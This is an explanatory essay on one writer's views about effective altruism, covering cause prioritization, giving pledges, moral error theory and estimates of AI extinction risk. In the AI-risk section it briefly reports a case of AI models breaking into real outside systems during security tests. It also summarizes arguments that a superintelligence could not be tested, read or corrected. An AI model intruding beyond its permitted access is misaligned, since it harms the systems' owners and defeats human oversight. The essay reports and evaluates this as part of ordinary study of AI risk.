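# Manuel Del Río Rodríguez on effective altruism and cause prioritization

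## The writer, the forum and the giving pledges

Manuel Del Río Rodríguez is a language teacher in Spain who writes about effective altruism (EA) as a sympathetic outsider. EA is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and the community that has grown up around it. In a 2026 comment, Del Río recalls becoming interested in EA only after the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the movement. Del Río had studied history and literature at university, and an early version of Del Río's profile mentions self-teaching in undergraduate mathematics and "the intellectual and moral foundations of EA".

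Del Río looks in books for arguments strong enough to change a mind. On LessWrong, a discussion site for people who want to reason better (they call themselves Rationalists, and many are also effective altruists), Del Río posts as manueldelrio. In one comment, Del Río recalls interpreting everything through Marxism for many years, and concludes that relying on a single framework like that can give a reader satisfying stories without accurate models of the world. Del Río also doubts that learning so much history brought better judgement or foresight than people trained in the sciences have. This experience may partly explain Del Río's wariness of EA, another body of thought with many answers, though Del Río does not make the connection.

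### Comparing causes

The basic argument for EA, as LessWrong's *Effective Altruism* puts it, is that most people would struggle to give a hundred times more money or time than they do now, but a little research into where to give could make their gifts roughly a hundred times more effective. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income, is more confident, saying that the best charities "can easily do 100 times more good" per dollar than a typical one. If that is right, someone who gives 1% of their income to one of the best charities does ten times as much good as someone on the same income who gives 10% to a typical one. The multiplier is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate, and its size depends on what the person estimating it counts as good.

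Cause prioritization applies the same thought to whole problem areas, such as global health, animal welfare and AI safety, and asks in which of them extra money or work would do the most. Effective altruists usually break the question into three factors. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Neglectedness is how little money and work the problem already attracts. Tractability is how much of the problem extra money or work would solve. Stated loosely, these are three things to bear in mind. With careful definitions they multiply:

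good per extra dollar = (good per percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources per extra dollar)

The first term measures scale, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. The percentages cancel, leaving good done per dollar. Neglectedness matters because a dollar is a larger fraction of a small budget than of a large one.

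Take two invented diseases, and suppose a donor has $1 million to spend on one of them.

| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost each year | 10 million | 1 million |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share of the problem that 1% more spending solves | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Increase in spending from the extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share of the problem that the extra $1 million solves | 0.01% | 0.5% |
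| Healthy years saved | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Disease B is a tenth the size of disease A and half as tractable, but the donor still does five times as much good there because current spending on it is a hundred times smaller. This result depends heavily on the tractability estimate. If 1% more spending solved only 0.005% of disease B, the same million would save 500 healthy years, and the donor would do more good by funding disease A. Tractability is usually the number people know least about, and for many causes there is nothing like trial data to estimate it from.

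Scale has a different problem. The two diseases can both be measured in healthy years of human life, but a disease and a battery farm have no common unit until somebody decides how much a year of a hen's suffering weighs against a year of a person's. That is a moral decision, so two people can agree on every fact about two causes and still rank them in opposite orders.

### The book club post

Most of the public argument about such rankings happens on the EA Forum, the community's main discussion site, which runs on the same software as LessWrong. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the net score is called karma. Votes from users with more karma count for more. In *NunoSempere's Quick takes*, NunoSempere argued in 2020 that upvotes on the EA Forum and LessWrong do not correlate that well with impact. NunoSempere's first reason was that upvotes also depend on how accessible or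 introductory a piece is.

Del Río's one known post on the Forum went up on 31 January 2023, less than three months after FTX failed. In *Online EA bookclub, anyone?* Del Río proposed to read at least one important EA book a month for a year, and invited others, probably fellow newcomers, to meet online and discuss them. The first three titles were:

- February: *The Scout Mindset*, by Julia Galef, on how to want to see what is true instead of defending what one already believes. Another Forum user had recommended it.
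- March: *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, which makes the case for longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority.
- April: *Doing Good Better*, also by MacAskill, an earlier and more general introduction to EA.

*Doing Good Better*, the April reading, explains how to choose between causes by their scale, neglectedness and tractability. For later months, Del Río was considering *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on risks to humanity's survival, and something by the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit.

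The post has 10 points, a little below the median of 15 for the eighteen posts the Forum's archive lists from that day, which is no surprise for a short practical notice. The day's highest score, 218, went to an essay whose author had reconsidered child marriage as a cause area. Two of the four comments on Del Río's post are his own replies.

One of the other two came from an organiser of EA Anywhere, an online group for people without a local one. The organiser, whom Del Río addresses as Alex, said the group had run a monthly book club for more than a year, and shared its past titles, its discussion questions and a ranked list of EA books. The club gives each book a single discussion, whereas other groups spread *The Precipice* over eight weeks and *What We Owe the Future* over six. Alex also suggested looking for reading partners on the group's Slack workspace, which has more than 4,000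 members. The commitment was light. In an event notice that points readers to EA Anywhere's book-club channel, the hosts planned to cover all of *What We Owe the Future* in one sitting, offered a second date, and welcomed people who had not finished the book. Del Río joined the Slack and said he might join the club, though he guessed it had already read the obvious first choices.

The remaining commenter asked why someone who was already enough of a "convinced EA" to post on the Forum would need to read any of the books. Del Río thought this looked a bit like trolling and called it a textbook case of begging the question, but answered it. Del Río rejected the label "convinced EA" and denied that posting on the Forum makes anyone one, but was interested in EA and thought that some degree of lower-case effective altruism was "probably a valid moral obligation" whatever one's philosophical position.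 Del Río likes detailed arguments, finds more of them in books than online, and finds print easier on the eyes. Del Río also needed solid arguments for some parts of EA that felt alien, and named utilitarianism (the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being) and the rights of creatures that are neither rational nor moral agents.

The commenter was right that much of EA's reasoning is free to read on the Forum, but wrongly assumed that Del Río had already accepted EA's conclusions. Someone who had might not need a book-length defence of them. The two doubts affect the inputs of cause prioritization. Someone who gives little moral weight to animals will rate the scale of factory farming as small, and someone who rejects utilitarianism may object to adding up benefits across people. Del Río did not apply either doubt to a choice between causes.

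It is hard to tell how much of the reading list Del Río finished. In a later LessWrong comment, manueldelrio mentions having gone through *The Scout Mindset*. Del Río's first LessWrong post, *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, discusses the book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence (an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task) would kill everyone. A footnote there lists "some chapters" of *The Precipice* among Del Río's earlier reading. Neither piece mentions MacAskill's books. The review does show the same habit of mind some years later. Del Río considers the Rationalists very intelligent and very honest, and so feels obliged to consider their arguments fairly. Del Río came away "not persuaded, but grateful", though taking the risk more seriously than before.

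### The pledges

Ord and MacAskill, both on Del Río's list of authors, helped start Giving What We Can in 2009. Its main commitment is the 10% Pledge, a public but not legally binding promise to give at least a tenth of one's income to effective charities. People who take the pledge can put an orange diamond (🔸) beside their names on social media and the EA Forum to make their giving visible to others.

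Members can also recruit friends. In *Join me to help end extreme poverty*, González describes growing up in a family that had fled Argentina for Sweden after the 1976 coup, and asks readers to consider the same pledge. González's "pledge club" has 23 pledgers in 10 countries, who have made 785 donations totaling $452,252. That averages about $576 per donation, or just under $20,000 per pledger. These figures cover only one member's circle, so they are probably a poor guide to the average pledger.

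Giving What We Can offers the Trial Pledge, marked by a blue diamond (🔹), to people who are not ready to promise a tenth of their income. Trial pledgers choose the percentage and the length of time. On an income of €30,000, the 10% Pledge comes to at least €3,000 a year until retirement, while a one-year trial at 2% comes to €600. Both pledges let givers choose the charity, so of two people with the same diamond, one may fund malaria nets and the other AI research.

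In October 2026 Del Río Rodríguez had the blue diamond on the Forum rather than the orange one. The early version of Del Río's profile, which lists 162 karma and 19 comments, has no diamond, so the symbol seems to have come later. Users add these symbols to their display names themselves, so the blue one is good evidence that Del Río wants others to know about a Trial Pledge, but it doesn't show the percentage, the duration or the recipients. Del Río has given no public reason for choosing a trial. The choice may be connected with the refusal to be a "convinced EA", as a trial might suit somebody still weighing the case, but people also choose one because money is tight or because they want to see how a smaller sum feels first.

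### What Del Río has written

Del Río's known writing on EA consists of the book club post and many comments on the Forum, most of the recent ones about a single hiring dispute. Del Río has also posted the book review, some notes on Yudkowsky's essays, and a long series of comments on whether moral claims can be true on LessWrong, and keeps a blog with chapter-by-chapter notes on the Yudkowsky and Soares book. There may well be more, but none of the known pieces ranks causes, explains the Trial Pledge or names a charity that Del Río supports.

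Del Río Rodríguez comes closest to a statement about causes in a 2026 comment describing two tendencies within EA, a division presented as only a mental model. The first tendency is more left-leaning and gives more weight to the movement's growth, its reputation and socially acceptable causes. The second is closer to the Rationalists and gives more weight to radical truth-seeking, strange or unpopular ideas, and quantitative arguments even when their conclusions are uncomfortable, with "comparatively more attention to AI and longtermism". In another comment, Del Río Rodríguez reports leaning "much closer" to the Rationalist tendency.

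It would be easy to read this as a vote for AI safety over global health. I don't think it supports that much.

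## Whether there is a duty to do good

Anyone who compares causes already assumes that doing good is worth the money. Del Río has written far more about that assumption than about the causes themselves. In early comments on the EA Forum, he accepts some duty to help others. But in a longer series of comments on LessWrong, most of them apparently later, he denies that there are any moral facts, which makes it hard to see what such a duty could consist of.

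### Kantian by instinct

Del Río Rodríguez told the sceptic in the book club thread that some lower-case effective altruism is probably an obligation whatever one's philosophy. In another early comment, he guessed that he was "by instinct and inclination" a very Kantian deontologist. Kantian deontologists follow Immanuel Kant in holding that reason gives us duties to treat people as ends in themselves, so lying to someone or merely using them is wrong even when it would produce more well-being overall. Del Río Rodríguez wrote that utilitarianism instinctively feels wrong but deserves a fair chance.

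The claim about obligation is easy to defend if "whatever one's philosophy" means whichever of the main theories of duty one accepts. Kant thought that we have a duty to help others, though he left people a lot of freedom over whom to help and how much. A Kantian donor can also prefer a charity that saves ten lives to one that saves one, as long as it doesn't harm anybody as a means to saving them. The more ambitious parts of EA are harder to defend across philosophies. Some effective altruists argue that a tiny chance of affecting astronomically many future lives can outweigh any good done to people alive today, and few people who reject the utilitarian method of adding up benefits would accept that. *Non-utilitarian effective altruism* finds a similar division in much of the criticism of the movement, in which critics like the charity but dislike the utilitarian philosophy that comes with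 it.

Del Río had not read enough to be sure, but thought he might be "a contractualist who wants to maximize utility". Contractualists hold that moral rules are the ones people could reasonably agree to live by together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* treats utilitarianism as the theory's main rival, so the combination needs explaining.

In T. M. Scanlon's version, which Suikkanen summarises, an act is right when it is allowed by principles no one could reasonably reject. Scanlon's best-known example is a television technician who is trapped under equipment and getting painful shocks during a World Cup match. Freeing him now would mean stopping the broadcast for fifteen minutes. A utilitarian adds up the viewers' disappointment, and with enough viewers it outweighs the technician's pain, so the station should leave him there. Scanlon compares complaints one person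 at a time. No single viewer's complaint is as serious as the technician's, so the station should free him.

If we compare people one at a time, numbers seem not to count. When a donor can save either one stranger or five, each of the five has the same complaint as the one, so a contractualist can't easily explain why the donor should save the five. Suikkanen mentions this among the standard objections to contractualism. It would be a serious defect in a guide to cause prioritization, which consists largely of comparing groups of different sizes.

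There are at least two ways to be a contractualist and still maximize utility. The economist John Harsanyi argued in the 1950s that people should choose the rules for a society as if they had an equal chance of turning out to be anyone in it. With n people, whose utilities under some set of rules are u₁ to uₙ, the chooser's expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

This is average utility, so a self-interested chooser picks the rules that maximize it. If the population is fixed, those rules also maximize total utility.

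The other way starts from the distinction in Eyal's *Non-Consequentialist Utilitarianism* (2014) between maximizing total utility and maximizing good consequences. A person can follow the rule "maximize total utility" without believing that a larger total is a better outcome. They might follow it because it is the rule people would agree to, though this reason goes beyond Eyal's argument. Del Río did not explain which sort of combination he meant.

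His difficulty with the rights of animals fits this background. Kant based moral status on rational agency, and an animal can neither agree to a rule nor reject one. Suikkanen lists the treatment of animals as another common objection to contractualism. For a utilitarian, the capacity to suffer is enough to give a hen moral status. But the Kantian instinct doesn't settle the question, because Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, argues that people do have duties to animals, and a contractualist can imagine a trustee bargaining on an animal's behalf.

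### The argument for error theory

All these theories assume that there are moral truths to find, or at least that some moral rules have authority over people who dislike them. Posting on LessWrong, manueldelrio rejects the assumption. He recalls that he once liked Kantian ethics partly because he disliked the alternative, a world in which ethics is only preference. Put in order, the argument scattered through the comments runs roughly as follows:

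1. Only rational, secular reasons can justify a moral claim.
2. If there are no moral facts, what remains of ethics is preferences and habits that helped individuals and groups survive.
3. Evolution and upbringing explain why people have strong moral feelings, whether or not there are moral facts.
4. No observation could distinguish a world with moral facts from a world without them.
5. Reason can show that beliefs are inconsistent or that a plan will fail, but it can't supply ultimate ends.

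Del Río concludes that nobody has good grounds for believing in moral facts. He puts moral realism in the same class as religion because people find both comforting and both help groups coordinate. He considers religion easier to test, since a god could appear and do supernatural things repeatedly and measurably.

The evolutionary part of the argument includes a story about how fairness began. In a fairly equal band of hunter-gatherers, no one is stronger than all the others combined, so the rest can gang up on a violent member and kill him at night. Notions of fairness start there, and people later extend them to other groups and the universe at large. This history is speculative, and even if it were right, it would not be enough to refute moral realism, because evolution also explains eyesight, which detects real things. A realist can reply that evolution made people clever enough to discover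 moral truths, just as they discovered mathematical ones. The story damages realism only if people have no other way to check their moral feelings, so the argument depends mostly on the claim about observation.

Del Río calls himself "inclined" to error theory, the view that moral claims are meant to state facts but that there are no moral facts. The label fits loosely, since a strict error theorist thinks "slavery is wrong" is meaningful but untrue. Del Río sometimes treats such sentences as meaningless, sometimes as expressions of preference, and sometimes as true by the standards of a particular society. Philosophers would count these as different theories, but on any of them a duty has no authority over someone who shares neither the preference nor the standards.

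### Slavery, ice cream and regret

Del Río sorts things into three tiers to explain where morality belongs. The top tier contains whatever exists independently of minds, such as the natural world and its laws. The middle tier contains things that exist because people collectively accept them. For example, a piece of paper is worth 100 dollars only because people share and enforce the practice of treating it that way. A whole society could abandon this practice, but one doubter cannot. The bottom tier is purely personal, like a preference for vanilla ice cream.

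Del Río places morality in the lower two tiers. A society's ban on theft is in the middle tier. One person's conviction that theft would be wrong whatever anybody thought is in the bottom tier, even though the person takes it to describe something in the top one, which an error theorist considers a mistake. Del Río doesn't think agreement can move a moral belief into the top tier either. Moral consensus has varied greatly between times and places, and a consensus that lasts may only have been useful to the community that held it.

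Another commenter objected that when many people accepted slavery, the world was really worse for it. Del Río shares the distaste for slavery but suspects that this judgment comes from hindsight. People absorb the values of their own time, apply them to the past and call the difference progress. On this view, a society with slavery is worse by our standards, and "worse" means nothing without some standard. Realists hold instead that slavery was always wrong and that many people failed to realise it. The Philosopher calls this position "Dogmatic Realism" and thinks it is open to many objections.

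The realist has the more natural account of the abolitionists, who believed that their societies were mistaken. Del Río can accept part of this account, since he allows that reason can expose inconsistency, and many defenders of slavery relied on false beliefs about the people they enslaved. But he would have to accept that a slave owner with accurate beliefs and consistent values was making no mistake. Many people will take that as a reason to reject error theory. Del Río would probably answer that evolution and upbringing would produce their reaction anyway, so the example seems unlikely to change either side's mind.

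Del Río uses ice cream to make two points. The first is that every "should" is a preference, like "I prefer vanilla", and no preference has more authority than another. The second is about trusting feelings. People evolved to enjoy fatty, sugary food, but their enjoyment doesn't show that it is good for them. Similarly, Del Río recoils from violence against the helpless but doesn't treat this reaction as evidence of a moral truth. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because we know that the taste for sugar misleads by measuring health separately, and nobody has a separate measure of right and wrong. The example shows that strong feelings can mislead, but not whether moral feelings do.

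Del Río compares regret, the thread's example of an experience that might reveal a moral truth, with 2+2=4. Anyone who doubts the sum can count again, or have somebody who wasn't there count, and the world constrains the answer. But regret, he argues, is evidence only of a state of mind, because if the person stopped feeling it, nobody could detect any other difference in the world.

The best objection in the exchange is that logic, mathematics and science also ultimately rest on intuitions. *Two Dogmas of LessWrong* makes a fuller realist case for this. Del Río grants that certainty may not be available anywhere, but replies that people can test their non-moral intuitions against the outside world, and that they suffer if they ignore it. Science needs mathematics, and reality appears to contain no logical contradictions, but he thinks moral facts are dispensable because everything observable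 would be exactly the same without them.

This reply is strong for science but works less neatly for mathematics. When two drops of water run together into one, we don't conclude that 1+1=1; we decide that drops were the wrong thing to count. Del Río also admits to mathematical platonism, the belief that mathematical objects exist independently of minds, which is hard to reconcile with a general suspicion of knowledge that doesn't come through the senses. So the argument depends on moral facts explaining nothing, which some philosophers dispute. Joshua Cohen, for example, has argued that the injustice of slavery helped to bring about its end. Del Río could answer that the suffering and resistance of enslaved people explain the same events, and that injustice adds nothing to the explanation.

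A realist might also ask why anyone should believe what the evidence supports, since no experiment reveals that "should" either. Del Río is consistent here, saying that there are no shoulds even in the top tier, only a reality that people ignore at their peril. On this view, his own attachment to truth-seeking, which he calls "quasi-religious", would be another preference.

### What a giving pledge could rest on

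If error theory is right, there are no moral obligations, so it can't be true, as Del Río earlier claimed, that some effective altruism is an obligation whatever one's philosophy. He has not publicly withdrawn that claim or tried to reconcile it with his later argument, so any account of what survives is inference. He may also have held both views at once and used "obligation" loosely.

A conditional version of the duty survives, since Del Río allows that once people accept certain goals, it can be true that some acts make those goals more likely to be met. Someone who wants fewer children to die of malaria but gives to a charity that barely reduces it is making an ordinary mistake about means. This supports the "effective" in effective altruism quite well. It also fits the later Forum comments, in which Del Río still writes about doing good and moral reservations, much as an astronomer can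 still talk about sunsets.

Agreement is a poor source for the goal itself. Del Río calls his view "anti-realist, contractualist", but it can't be Scanlon's contractualism. Scanlon bases morality on facts about the reasons people have to accept or reject principles, and somewhat regrets the name because it suggests a contract. Del Río denies that anyone has reasons for ultimate ends beyond their own desires, so his view is closer to a bargain for mutual benefit. He can even imagine that different creatures, without ever meeting, would arrive at the same best arrangement for cooperating. But a morality of mutual benefit gives people the least reason to help those whom effective altruists most want to help. A donor in Spain gets little back from a bargain with a child in a malarial region, and nothing from one with a hen or with people born in a thousand years.

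Coordination better explains why people keep a pledge than why they make one. A public promise belongs to Del Río's middle tier, along with money, because it creates expectations that one person can't wish away. Displaying the pledge's diamond symbol beside one's name may also encourage others to give. Neither effect would motivate someone who didn't already want to help.

That leaves preference as a reason to do good. In *Beyond the Surf and Spray*, an error theorist proposes replacing the question of what morality requires with "How shall I live?", and answers with "desirism", the view that people should act on their considered desires. A desirist can take a giving pledge because, on reflection, they want to spend some of their money helping strangers. The essay also describes fictionalism, which means living as if morality existed while knowing that it doesn't. That would probably suit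 Del Río less, because he dislikes self-deception.

*Moral Anti-Realism* (Gloor, 2022), a sequence of nine posts, gives a fuller account of how this could work for effective altruists. Gloor thinks people choose life goals much as they choose careers. A person can adopt doing good impartially as a life goal and pursue it seriously without believing that everyone else must. Some people who doubt moral realism act as if it were true because they think that otherwise nothing they do matters much. Gloor replies that the things they care about would still matter to them if moral realism were false.

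Gloor and Del Río disagree about how much of ethics remains without moral realism. Del Río gives moral realism the same status as religion. Gloor points out that atheists put nothing in God's place, whereas anti-realists still find structure in morality and can reason about it. On Gloor's account, people can be wrong about their own values because they might value something else if they were wiser and better informed. Del Río expects his anti-realism to make him "very unreceptive" to ethical arguments for changing his preferences. Gloor's account gives Del Río a reason to consider such arguments, and so does Del Río's own view that reason can expose inconsistency. For example, a person who cares about suffering but ignores it in hens may be inconsistent.

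Listening may not produce a single answer. Gloor calls morality "'real' but under-defined", meaning that some moral questions have several defensible answers. Doing good impartially is under-defined in this way, so two donors who both adopt this goal could weigh hens against people differently without either being mistaken.

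## How much weight to give AI risk

Whether AI is likely to kill everyone is a question of fact, unlike how much a hen's suffering counts, which may have no single answer. Del Río has written more about AI risk than about any other question that bears on choosing a cause. He started by asking a beginner's questions in 2023 and gave a rough numerical estimate in a book review, apparently in late 2025.

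### Shackles on God

In April 2023, a team writing an introductory guide to AI safety invited questions on the EA Forum in *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones*. Del Río Rodríguez asked how tractable people considered the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting a very capable AI to pursue goals that humans would endorse. He had mostly heard Eliezer Yudkowsky's account, and wrote that it was so bleak that even someone who accepted it might as well do nothing and enjoy life while it lasted.

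The reply was that alignment research was "not going very well". Researchers had made progress where it helped companies sell products, for example by training models on people's ratings of their answers, but had made little progress in years on several core problems. A donor can't tell from this one person's summary what more money would do, since slow progress in a small field could mean that the problem is hopeless or that hardly anyone is working on it.

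Del Río also asked whether alignment was even conceivable. A fail-safe to keep a vastly superior mind serving human values sounded to him "like trying to put shackles on God". One participant answered that an AI that valued helping people wouldn't need shackles, because it would want to be nice. This is a good answer, because the comparison assumes that the AI already wants something else. But the same participant thought an AI was unlikely to still care about humans after improving itself many times, especially in competition with other AIs. Another agreed that humans couldn't control something smarter than themselves and hoped for a "Guardian AGI" that would make the decisions for them, but didn't know how anyone would build one.

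### Failed prophecies and the Trinity test

In another early comment, Del Río argued that because past predictions of the end of the world have all failed, someone who knows nothing about AI can reasonably demand extraordinary evidence that it will cause doom. He called this "some pretty strong induction" and said that he was speaking as a person ignorant of the topic. *The credibility of apocalyptic claims*, an undergraduate's essay on the Forum, uses a similar argument to rank climate change above AI alignment, on the grounds that predictions of AI doom resemble Christian prophecies and predictions of climate disaster don't.

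The track record of extinction prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record a correct one. Survivors see only failures, whether the past dangers were small or large. *Memetic Judo #1* also offers a rival induction. It points out that the most damage people can do with their technology has grown from clubs to gunpowder to nuclear arsenals, and infers that it will eventually cover the whole earth. Which induction to trust depends on whether AI is more like religions or weapons, and deciding that requires looking at AI itself. Del Río's induction is a fair reason to start out sceptical.

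Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist active on the Forum, had suggested on a podcast that humanity pause AI development for "just a few centuries". Del Río also thought this extremely unlikely, at least before a practical example of the harm AI can do, "a Trinity test of sorts" (Trinity was the first nuclear explosion, in July 1945). Miller conceded that such a long pause might not be likely. He had mainly wanted to remind people that AI might be a change on the scale of the evolution of multicellular life, and that companies were managing it on a quarterly timescale.

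Waiting for a Trinity test is risky because it may come late. The original took place three weeks before Hiroshima, and an arms race followed. In the April 2023 thread, one participant sorted possible AI warnings by severity, from hacking and harmless escapes up to AI systems seizing political power, and expected the milder ones to slow development somewhat. Another gave a 50% chance of AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2027, and expected a couple of mild warnings and then nothing worse until it was too late to act. "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents" (Anthropic, September 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, after testers had told them they were in a simulation. These are mild warnings on the first participant's scale, and no pause of the kind Miller wanted has followed.

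### The book review

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put their case to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, by the LessWrong user dvd, gave Del Río the idea of reviewing the book too. In Del Río's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot choose the goals AI systems acquire in training, and that a superintelligence would eliminate humans as a side effect of pursuing its own goals, much as humans harm other species without hating them. They add that nobody could test such a system safely, read its reasoning or undo a mistake. They therefore want a worldwide halt to research that could lead to superintelligence, with chip controls, international surveillance and possibly military deterrence.

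*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* makes four main complaints, one of which is that the argument feels quasi-religious. Untestability, irreversibility, opacity and sudden catastrophe seem to Del Río like too many "unlikely and cursed characteristics" to occur together, and too convenient for a story in which nerds save the world. He adds in a footnote that the story could still be true.

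This complaint would be strong if the characteristics were independent, since four independent conditions with a 50% chance each would all hold only about 6% of the time. But a system much cleverer than its overseers would probably be hard to test, read and correct for the same reason, so the joint probability could be much higher. One commenter thought the argument needed only two steps: people may soon build something much smarter than themselves, and when a powerful entity and a powerless one want the same resources, the powerless one does badly. For example, chimpanzees survive where humans leave room for them. This shorter argument is easier to believe partly because it leaves out the question Del Río had asked in 2023, whether developers could give the AI friendly aims.

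Del Río also doubts Yudkowsky and Soares's expertise, since neither trains nor tests the most advanced models. A commenter who had worked on machine learning on and off, including in industry, replied that the experience had barely informed their views on extinction. In the commenter's view, top engineers learn how to train better models, which is different from learning how to control a superintelligence. The best judges would have practical experience and would also have thought about the risk for a long time. But Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the leading labs because they think the labs are bringing extinction closer, so their lack of credentials is weak evidence about their competence.

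manueldelrio agreed about who the best judges would be, but thought that they too held very different views and did not, on average, share the book's. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) for roughly two decades. It was a funded organisation outside the labs, and an obvious place to acquire practical knowledge without speeding up the race. From outside, much of its work looked to him like abstract theory. Another commenter, with decades of work close to machine learning, shared this impression of MIRI in the 2010s, though the same person still rated the danger very high. Where the authors see Russian roulette with six bullets loaded, this commenter would guess four or five. So a poor opinion of MIRI's research doesn't have to lead to a low estimate of the risk.

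The third complaint is that the authors cite prominent experts when they agree with them and dismiss the field as naive when they don't. A commenter saw no contradiction, because experts can know that a risk is unacceptable without knowing how to reduce it. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't explain why readers should trust the field's judgment about the danger more than its judgment about the remedy. The Center for AI Safety (September 2026), in "AISN #81", reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%. One researcher's estimate can't establish what the field as a whole believes, but hands-on experience evidently doesn't always make people relaxed about the risk.

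Finally, Del Río finds the proposed halt unworkable and suspects that the authors do too. A commenter objected that the book ends with practical advice for politicians and citizens, and told a story about a cyclist who races hard with a 3% chance of winning. Del Río accepted that the authors hadn't given up. But he replied that extreme pessimism follows almost automatically if only near-wartime restrictions count as reducing the risk, and he wasn't convinced that the authors had looked hard enough for "intermediate, messy, politically imperfect interventions".

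A separate exchange concerned whether people act on distant threats at all. One commenter recalled that programmers could have foreseen the Y2K bug in the 1960s but did most of the repairs in 1999. Del Río offered acid rain and the ozone layer as counterexamples, since governments dealt with both without a clear deadline. He thought action depends on whether people understand the size of a risk, are fairly certain of it and know what to do, and he saw big problems with all three for AI. The commenter accepted the examples but thought they differed from AI. Campaigners against acid rain could show photographs of dead lakes. Warnings about the ozone hole could mention "radiation" and "cancer", and the industry involved was fairly small. This fits the remark about a Trinity test, since Del Río expects governments to act on visible harm, but the book's authors expect the first unmistakable harm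 to leave no chance to act.

### One in five

After reading the book, Del Río was inclined to take the risk more seriously. He could see how the conclusion followed from the premises, but he gave the premises limited credence. Informed and rational experts disagree strongly and have no principled way to settle the question, so his estimate is more conservative than the book's 90% or more. He writes that even a figure of around one in five would be "absurdly high", and that he would support strong countermeasures against a risk of that size.

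It is unclear whether one in five is Del Río's own estimate or an example of a conservative one. He gives no time limit, and the figure could be the chance of extinction overall or the chance if somebody builds a superintelligence. He doesn't calculate it, so it is probably best read as well below 90% but still far too high.

Deferring to experts can also produce an average that none of them believes. If 15 experts in 100 said 90% and the other 85 said 8%, the mean would be about 20%. One commenter told Del Río that no reliable consensus existed and that he would have to judge the arguments for himself. But Del Río is comfortable deferring to people who know more, and he lists several reviews he found reasonable. One of them, Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, calls the book more accessible than its authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent".

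Del Río gives AI risk more weight than he once did. He used to demand extraordinary evidence, and he now supports strong countermeasures even though he is not persuaded. He gave no figure in 2023, so it is unclear how far he has moved.

### What the number does to a ranking

When donors compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability, the probability of extinction is part of scale. *All AGI safety questions welcome especially basic ones* contains a useful calculation that counts only people alive today. Suppose a donor has $500 million. The charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell prevent a death for roughly $5,000, so donating to them would save about 100,000 people. The same money would roughly double the total that Open Philanthropy, a large EA funder, had spent on AI safety. With 8 billion people alive, spending it on AI safety would save more lives in expectation if it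 cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.00125 percentage points. One participant's guesses came to a cut of 0.004 points, about three times the break-even figure, and the others agreed that such rough numbers could favor either option.

The same method shows how much Del Río's disagreement with the book matters. If r is the risk of extinction from AI and t is the share of that risk the $500 million would remove, then

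expected lives saved = 8 billion × r × t

The values of t below are invented, and the figure to beat is 100,000.

| Share of the risk removed (t) | Lives saved if r = 90% | Lives saved if r = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 72 million | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 720,000 | 160,000 |
| 0.003% | 216,000 | 48,000 |
| 0.001% | 72,000 | 16,000 |

The choice of cause depends more on t than on the probability of doom. Lowering that probability from 90% to 20% divides the result by 4.5 in every row, while moving from the top row to the bottom divides it by 1,000. AI safety ranks higher in both columns of the first two rows and lower in both columns of the last. Using Del Río's risk estimate instead of Yudkowsky's therefore changes the ranking only in the third row, or more exactly, only if t is between about 0.0014% and 0.006%.

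A high estimate of the risk can even weaken the case for giving. Someone who is 90% sure of doom because nothing seems to help may choose a t of 0.001%, which gives 72,000 expected lives saved. A donor at 20% who thinks that messy, partial measures work a little might choose 0.01%, which gives 160,000. Del Río makes a similar point in his early remark about enjoying life while it lasts, since accepting Yudkowsky's bleak account could be a reason to do nothing. If alignment is like shackling God, technical research has a t of zero and no level of risk can justify funding it, though work to slow AI down might still be worthwhile.

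### Pascal's mugger

The review also expresses strong distrust of "Pascalian muggings". In the philosophers' example, a mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward big enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile in expectation. Most people conclude that something is wrong with letting tiny chances of huge stakes decide what they do.

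Del Río's estimate of one in five is too high for AI risk to count as a Pascal's mugging. It is higher than the chance of dying in Russian roulette with one bullet, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. His distrust of long chains of hypotheticals is a reason to choose a lower estimate, but he can't settle on one in five and also dismiss the risk as tiny.

The objection fits better when it is about what a donor can change. With r at 20% and t at 0.01%, the whole $500 million has a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing extinction. A $1,000 share has a 1 in 25 billion chance, which saves 0.32 lives in expectation, compared with 0.2 if the money goes to GiveWell's charities. Refusing to act on such odds is understandable, but the individual share is probably the wrong thing to judge by, since people have good reason to vote even though a single vote rarely decides an election.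 With t at 1%, the full sum would have a 1 in 500 chance of preventing extinction, which is an ordinary long shot. So whether AI safety is a Pascalian cause also depends mostly on tractability.

### Whether other causes still matter

The table counts the 100,000 people as saved whatever happens later, which favors global health if everyone may die soon. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless*, a 2025 post by the research group Rethink Priorities, examines the claim that AI makes other work nearly worthless. Some people who make this claim expect a well-behaved superintelligence to solve the other problems, others expect a badly behaved one to kill everyone, and others think AI will change the world so much that present plans will be obsolete.

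Rethink Priorities doubts all of these arguments. Intelligence alone may not remove the political and cultural obstacles to ending factory farming, and companies could use AI to make the farms more profitable. If AI does solve a problem in five years, the progress made before then still counts. Work in other areas also keeps its value in the futures where humanity avoids extinction.

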